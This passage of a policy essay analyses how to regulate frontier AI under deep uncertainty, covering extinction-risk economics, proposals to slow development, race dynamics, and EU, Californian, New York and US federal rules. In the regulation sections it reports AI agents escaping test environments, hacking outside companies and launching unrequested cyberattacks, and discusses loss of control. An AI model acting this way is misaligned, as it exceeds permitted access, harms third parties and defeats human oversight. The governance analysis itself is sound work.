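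The danger is also only partly measurable. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether governments could license AI models as they license drugs. Drug approval deals with a product regulators can identify, a known company that makes it, and harms they can list and count. Carpenter finds that frontier AI fits this approach badly because it is hard to say what the regulated product is, nobody can list all the harms, and many developers might one day build powerful models out of regulators' sight. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons come closest to a drug trial, but no comparable test exists for loss of control.

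The number of producers matters too. Few companies made the chemicals covered by the ozone treaty, and Carpenter thinks that requiring approval for AI would be more feasible if it also had few producers. Drug companies have a strong motive to cooperate with the FDA because their profits depend on future approvals. AI developers that frequently release new models would have the same motive, unless they could move to a country that didn't require approval.

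Carpenter is more hopeful about revising the rules, and suggests that AI policies may be easier to reverse than policies in other fields. If so, governments could try parts of an approval system without committing to all of it, and AI regulation would resemble the recombinant DNA rules more than the 1962 drug law. But this advantage would apply only to restrictions, because tightening a rule would not bring back weights that a developer had already released.

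The banking evidence suggests relying on a few crude measures when there is little experience to learn from, and AI regulators have no record of catastrophes. Developers would also have a strong interest in satisfying the measures without becoming any safer, as banks had when they calculated their own risk weights. After Asilomar, the people who wanted looser rules produced much of the evidence for loosening them, and the evidence was good. AI developers would have the same motive, but with far more money at stake, so regulators would need someone other than the developers to check the results.

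## What slowing frontier AI would cost and what it would buy

Nobody knows what people would miss if governments slowed frontier AI, because its best outcomes are as unfamiliar as its worst. When a generic drug is delayed, by contrast, doctors already know the value of what patients are missing. Sunstein and the legal scholar Arden Rowell argue that regulators who study worst cases should also study best cases, including the extreme ones that Sunstein calls "miracles".

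If a technology's benefits have a fat tail, a small chance of an enormous benefit can account for most of its expected value. Suppose AI has a 99% chance of bringing benefits worth 5 and a 1% chance of bringing benefits worth 1,000. The expected value is about 15, and two-thirds of it comes from the 1% chance. An analyst who left out that chance because nobody could describe the benefit would make the same mistake as one who left out an unquantified catastrophe.

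However, a delay usually postpones a miracle rather than cancelling it. At a discount rate of 5%, receiving the 1,000 a year late reduces its present value by about 48, while a permanent ban eliminates all of it. For people who die in the meantime, a delay does cancel the miracle.

### How much risk wealth can justify

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. The answer depends mainly on how much people who are already rich value extra consumption. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption, in line with American estimates of the value of a statistical life.

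In a simplified version, today's consumption is 1 and being dead has a utility of 0. Under logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, a year of life with consumption c has a utility of 6 + ln(c). If people have a risk aversion of 2, as in many of Weitzman's examples, the utility is 7 − 1/c. Both formulas give 6 today. If AI will either raise consumption to c or kill everyone, people should accept the gamble as long as the chance of extinction is below

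1 − 6/u(c)

where u(c) is the utility of a year of life after the gain.

| Consumption rises | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% |
| 100-fold | 43% | 14% |
| 10,000-fold | 61% | 14% |

Under logarithmic utility, a large enough economic gain justifies almost any risk. With a risk aversion of 2, utility can never exceed 7, so no amount of wealth justifies a risk above 1 in 7. Utility has this ceiling because the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people grow richer. The same diminishing value of consumption is what lets terrible losses dominate in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

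In Jones's main example, people can stop using AI at any time and keep what they have gained. AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Another year of AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing that much cancels out the 10% gain. Under logarithmic utility, people should use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%.

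These cutoffs are based only on AI's effect on income, but AI might also lengthen lives. Extra years don't lose their value as people get richer, so they can justify much more risk. If AI doubled the time people had left as well as raising their consumption a hundredfold, the simplified formula would give an acceptable risk of up to 57%, even with a risk aversion of 2. Jones discounts the future and assumes AI halves the death rate. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the acceptable risk then rises from a few percent to roughly 25% or 30%.

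Many of the extinction risk estimates discussed earlier fall below these limits, but that doesn't make full speed the best policy, because Jones's gamble is a choice between AI and no AI. If a slower or better-funded approach would bring most of the same benefits with less danger, people should prefer it even when the original gamble was acceptable.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that if a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of national income annually, assuming the money removed the danger completely. Jones then models safety spending that may be only partly effective, and finds that for most plausible assumptions the United States should still spend at least 1% of its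 income each year, or roughly $300 billion. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

### Whose lives count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularise the fear of losing control of AI, makes a strong case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by keeping their death rate as low as a healthy young adult's. Developing it would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

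An argument for developing superintelligence does not by itself justify hurrying, because people could develop it later, when it is safer. During each year of delay, about 0.75% of the world's population would die. If superintelligence built today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, waiting another year would be worthwhile for the average person as long as it lowered that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. By this measure, rapid progress in safety research could easily justify a few years' delay, but slow progress could not. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

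The argument depends on Bostrom's explicit ethical choice to count only people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A government that plans for its citizens' grandchildren, as most claim to do in climate policy, can't use the 97% figure without explaining why AI is different.

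### What people could do with the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants to slow it down. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

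Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace of frontier AI. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents also launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

AI may also do much of the safety research, but as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out, it still matters how long the AI systems have to do that work before developers build the next generation.

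Slowing down can increase the danger if nobody learns anything in the extra time. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguish danger that builds up over time from danger that comes with each advance. A model in use can go wrong in any month, so the longer society stays at a dangerous stage, the greater the total risk. Training a more powerful model is dangerous in itself, and spreading the same advances over more years does not reduce that danger. Faster development can therefore be safer if it gets society through a dangerous stage sooner.

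Suppose AI has ten more advances to come. Each advance carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each month between advances carries a 0.2% risk. The total risk is about 15% if each advance takes three months and about 20% if each takes six. If safety research in the extra time halves both risks throughout, the six-month total falls to about 10%. The research has to reduce both risks by just over a quarter to make up for the longer exposure.

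The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four ways for the US government to slow its companies down. It could temporarily forbid them to improve their most capable models, while still letting them use all their computing power to serve customers. It could reserve perhaps 70% of that power for customers and 25% for safety research, and make companies publish the research so that none would gain much by passing off capabilities work as safety work. It could allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Or it could cap the existential risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors, at 1% a month, for example.

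The AI Futures Project thinks the cap would be best if governments could make it work, because companies could avoid slowing down by becoming safer. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. The example cap is also very high compared with US aviation rules, which allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

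### Limiting both the danger and the delay

A government that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe may also want to limit how long the cap delays AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when it can guarantee both limits. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard rate of every later AI model.

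In an example Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, AI at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The ceiling on the hazard rate is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would create a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so the lab would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, a lab that used all its computing power for safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17.2 months in total. It has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could both keep the hazard within the ceiling and limit the delay to 12 months.

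Reaching 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI model. The best policy Gan constructs for low productivity needs 0.69. Under this policy, the lab spends 12 months on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after the delay the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

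| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Risk of catastrophe | AI services lost over five years | AI services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% | All |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then some spare computing power for safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

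The table gives the risk under each slower policy at the lowest productivity for which that policy works. The loss over five years is only 13%, even though customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, because AI services become so much more valuable later on. A company that depended on customers' payments would struggle to survive such a policy without government support.

All these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurements. The project gave its 75% risk at full speed, and its risk of about 40% under a well-run cap, only "for the sake of example". Gan treated the 40% case as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. He found that a month of ordinary research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, but nobody has measured how much it actually removes. Starting from a much lower risk at full speed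 would not change the 0.57 or the 0.69, because Gan's ceiling would fall in proportion.

The model is therefore more useful for identifying which number regulators need than for predicting the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, reserving computing power for customers and safety would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario, because AI would spend longer at dangerous levels. Restricting AI research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points. A regulator needs some evidence that safety research works to justify slowing AI down, and some evidence that the danger is small to justify leaving it alone.

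Even with the ceiling, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would be 77% if the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months. The risk in the table is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

People who want to slow AI also disagree about when to do it. The AI Futures Project would prefer most of the extra time to come late, when the danger is greatest and capable AI can help with the research. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is best because whatever researchers learn protects every later model. A 12-month pause at the start, in which the lab moves its capability research effort to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. But if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half the knowledge from weaker models becomes useless, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests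 that early knowledge may lose much of its value. Researchers could test this by checking how well safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next.

Labs can gain some safety without delaying AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a lab that moves computing power from its customers to safety research while developing AI at full speed. If it moves most of that computing power early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two of the 18 months of services. The case for slowing down therefore has to rest on the safety it adds beyond what companies could achieve by moving resources.

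### Rivals

Gan's 12-month deadline represents a rival that never reacts, but real developers respond to each other. In an invented example, two companies each choose whether to develop AI fast or slowly. The prize is worth 100. They share it equally if they go at the same speed, and otherwise the faster company gets 90. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each company 100. Its probability is 5% if both go slowly, 20% if one goes fast and 25% if both do. The table shows one company's average payoff.

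| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 42.5 | −12 |
| Company goes fast | 52 | 12.5 |

Each company does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 12.5 each, although each would get 42.5 if both went slowly.

The outcome depends on how much each company thinks it would lose in a catastrophe. If the loss is between about 163 and 590, a company will go slowly when it trusts its rival to do the same, and otherwise go fast, so a reliable way for the companies to check on each other could be enough to slow them both down. Above 590, a company will go slowly even if its rival doesn't.

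Economists have studied such races more formally. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety, and consider what a planner would choose. As Gan describes it, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) follows a race as it unfolds, with a safety threshold that the racers' choices do not affect. The models cover different parts of the problem, since firms in the first choose only once and so can't respond when a rival breaks a promise.

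A national limit could solve this problem among a country's own companies but not between countries. *Radical Optionality* warns that overly strict rules may drive AI development to places with less oversight. Suppose slowing down cuts a leading country's risk of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but might let a rival whose risk is 30% overtake it. Slowing down makes the world safer as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 50%. If the rival's risk is 60%, that chance has to be below 20%.

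The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead over China. It puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. A US slowdown would therefore slow China too. American companies are also poorly protected against foreign spies, so racing ahead might just give China a better model to steal. If China came too close, the United States could speed up again.

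These are good reasons to think that a short delay would not give China the lead, but they don't support a long one. They also depend on officials knowing how close China was and agreeing in time to lift the limit. Gan's 8% covers only the leading country's own development, so the risk to the world would be higher if a careless rival later built the same systems. The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement, which it thinks could gain years or even decades. But unused computing power would pile up in the meantime, and if the agreement collapsed, AI could advance very quickly.

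Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants US law to slow development at the frontier, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside each company. The evaluators would make it easier for companies to trust one another's promises. He also supports negotiating with China while keeping export controls.

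Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and related work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

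The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a delay of 14 days per model generation absurdly little. If six more generations separate Anthropic from the point of no return, the delays add up to 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do. Scott Alexander has argued against this position. In the invented example, one company's decision to slow down lowers the risk only from 25% to 20% if its rival keeps racing. Stopping alone would achieve more if it alarmed the public or persuaded the rival to stop too, and Häggström and Alexander disagree largely about how likely that is.

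The voluntary delays are small even by the standards of Gan's optimistic scenario. By Gan's formula, if the only lab at the frontier paused for six weeks at the start of the 18-month period and then resumed its original path, the risk would fall from 75% to about 71%. A pause by one of several competing companies would probably achieve less. But Amodei says a six-week delay is substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its position if it delayed for much longer.

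Some critics object to a company setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that governments should decide the pace democratically, rather than any single lab. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in the rules. Still, a law binding every American developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage that makes a company reluctant to wait more than 14 days.

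## How current rules for frontier AI deal with unknown risk

Anthropic chose its 14-day wait and can drop it at any time. Developers of frontier AI also face government rules. By December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force, New York's was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and the US federal government was running a nominally voluntary system.

| | What triggers a duty | What the rule restricts | Who must show what | How easily officials can reverse it |
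|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | More than 10^25 operations in training, unless the developer shows the model is an exception | Nothing in advance, but officials can withdraw a model | Developer must assess and reduce the risks | The Commission can change the threshold, but only new legislation can change the duties |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | False statements about the danger | Developer must publish its own safety rules and follow them | Only through the legislature |
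| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Operating without filing a statement | Same, with faster incident reports | The regulator can add reporting duties |
| US federal approach | Officials' judgment about a particular model | Release of the model, or who may use it | Unclear, because the framework is unpublished | Within weeks |

None of the three laws sets a minimum probability of catastrophe, so regulators can apply them without deciding whose estimate is right. However, the laws concentrate on foreseeable harms. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human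 oversight, or evading control. The EU's definition of systemic risk, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm. These laws therefore handle Knightian uncertainty better than ignorance. A developer must consider whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, even though nobody knows how likely that is, but has no clear duty to look for kinds of disaster that nobody has imagined.

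### Europe's duties for the most advanced models

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the criteria as the technology develops (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on GPAI providers*). Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use (reproduced in SpringLex, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024).

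Most of these developers have signed a code of practice, which they can follow to show that they comply. Under a provision that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a developer that follows neither the code nor an official standard must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. Either way, the developer has to show that it manages the risks properly. Druzin and his co-authors would impose a heavier burden, requiring the developer to prove a model safe before selling it.

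The Act's strongest precautions are powers that the Commission holds in reserve. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order developers to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls talks with developers "a first tool of choice", with the powers available if talks are not enough.

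The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it emerged that the office had also asked about two incidents from the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). By December 6 officials were assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month,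 according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, which suggests that the Act should cover a test that goes wrong. But the duties fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it has no such duties for a model it has not yet released. If that argument succeeded, the Act would offer the least protection against the newest and most poorly understood models.

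The AI Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several policy groups and researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their computing power and test results. One of those groups, Pour Demain, has found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the group recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

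### Europe's postponement of its high-risk duties

The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. In July 2026 the EU postponed them. The deadline for stand-alone systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028. The duties for the most advanced models did not change.

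The postponement was restraint, but the EU justified it on practical grounds rather than by doubting the danger. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, but the final text sets fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the dates will not move if the standards are ready early or evidence of harm appears.

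The EU took about eight months to turn the Commission's proposal into law. The same regulation also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, so legislators tightened the Act as well as loosening it. This is some evidence against Finkelstein's fear that early rules become permanent. But postponing the duties was fairly easy, because companies did not yet have to comply with them.

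### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, a bill California's governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they will do if it is. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

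SB 53 makes if-then commitments enforceable by requiring a developer to comply with its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and chooses the thresholds, and it can weaken them later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, so a developer can release one if its own framework allows it.

California's law covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's, because its duties apply to companies that have started training a frontier model. Its weakness is its narrow definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days. The definition covers loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers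 without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report it. Yet such near misses are among the best evidence regulators could get before a catastrophe. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI says voluntary company reports have proved insufficient, and wants mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which required safeguards against "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

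The New York State Senate's amended text no longer contains the safeguards requirement. It uses California's definition of an incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one. A large developer must file a statement with its owners' identities and contact details before operating a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the regulator does not assess the model. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be about $300 million.

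The two states also differ in who can update the rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. New York's regulator can demand additional information without returning to the legislature, which should help if an incident reveals an unforeseen danger. The federal government may try to overturn both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

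### Whether the thresholds track danger

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, although both are meant to identify models that might cause a catastrophe. Neither is set at a known point where models become dangerous, and a fixed threshold becomes less strict as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level every year, a dangerous ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would drop below the American threshold after one year and below the European one after a little more than three.

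California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The EU can respond faster because the Commission can amend its criteria. The EU can also correct some false positives, since a developer can try to show that a large model is harmless.

A threshold based on dangerous abilities would match the risk more closely than one based on training computation, but nobody can test a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the computation in advance, and an outsider may be able to check it. Training computation is therefore a reasonable way to decide who has to run tests, as long as nobody treats a model below the threshold as safe.

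The revenue threshold serves a different purpose by sparing small companies most of the paperwork, which reduces the advantage that Stigler expected established firms to gain from regulation. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a safety framework, though it would still have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A fast-growing company could also escape the main duties for a time, because the threshold uses the previous year's revenue.

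### The US withdrawals

The US government went further than the EU or the states by restricting particular models, although it had no law designed for this. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create a licensing system.

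On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. In the meantime, the government had pressured OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of organisations that officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this should not become "the long-term default".

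The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". That describes the incentives fairly, because a company that has seen a competitor lose access to its market has a strong reason to seek approval before a release. But an ordinary licensing system would also give companies published criteria and a way to challenge a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and suggests that the administration was motivated more by its feud with Anthropic than by the model's danger.

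The withdrawal was a clear case of precaution, and it was easy to reverse because Anthropic still controlled the models. It may also have been cheap. If the models brought society $10 billion of benefits a year, 19 days without them cost about $520 million. That is worth paying if it lowers the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by at least about 1 in 190,000. However, a short withdrawal lowers the probability only if someone uses the time to find or fix a danger, and outsiders cannot judge whether that happened without published reasons and test results. The withdrawal also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of an extraordinary intervention, because it restricted a product over anticipated harm and bypassed normal rulemaking.

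AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues for restraint, with industry standards developing from experience in place of government vetting. Like Wildavsky's trial and error, that approach works only if people survive the mistakes.

### Whether any rule has changed developers' conduct

The clearest changes in companies' conduct came from the federal interventions, which made Anthropic withdraw two models and OpenAI limit a third. These changes affected who could use the models and when, but they are not evidence that either company made its models safer.

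There is little evidence that California's law has changed anything. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law's main requirement largely made existing practice mandatory. From 2027, officials must publish annual summaries of critical incidents, but these will contain only anonymised, combined information.

The EU has at least obtained information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the Commission's first demands under its new powers, and the same outlet reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The European Commission says its talks with developers aim to improve how they assess and mitigate risks, but it gives no example of a developer delaying, withholding or redesigning a model as a result, and no clear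 public example has emerged elsewhere. The lack of examples is weak evidence of failure, because the enforcement powers are only four months old and a developer might become more careful without announcing it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could show whether developers do what they say. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot block publication. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

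Evaluators with this access can compare a company's public statements with its internal evidence. Limits on what they can study may matter more than redactions, because readers can see that a passage is missing but may never learn about an experiment that was outside the agreed scope. Delays also matter when models change quickly. If a report takes a month to write and the company asks for a two-month delay, it will appear three months after the evaluation ends, when the company may be about to replace the model.

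Both companies also entered these arrangements voluntarily, and SB 53 would not stop either from ending its arrangement. The law requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and how much they helped assess a new model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Legislators could close this gap by requiring independent evaluation.

### Preparing law for rare disasters

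In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Noam Kolt argued that early proposals for AI regulation, including the EU's, neglected rare, society-wide disasters. Kolt suggested five principles: regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use varied measures, choose measures that can expand quickly, keep testing new ones, and give more weight to the worst outcomes in cost-benefit analysis.

Current laws follow Kolt's first principle better than the proposals Kolt criticised, since they cover general-purpose models and name some of the catastrophes people fear. They do worse on the second, which is that safeguards should have uncorrelated failures. Safeguards that always fail together protect people no better than one. The EU, California and New York laws all start from a computing threshold and rely heavily on developers' own assessments, so having three laws adds less protection than it seems.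 Embedded evaluators add a more independent check.

The differences between the laws could help regulators apply Kolt's fourth principle. Once New York's law takes effect, officials will be able to compare its 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day deadline and see whether faster reports are more useful or just less complete. The fifth principle is harder to apply because regulators would still have to decide how much extra weight to give the worst outcomes, as they would when choosing Farber's α.

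Britain hopes to put some of these measures into an international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office in November 2026, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Uuk reports that the EU is also pursuing a global agreement.

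Burnham wants to act as a precaution because he fears that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. But disclosure and independent checks mainly produce information. The compact is still a proposal, so it is not yet clear what would trigger its duties or who would enforce them. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so developers in Britain may have no such law to follow while negotiations continue.
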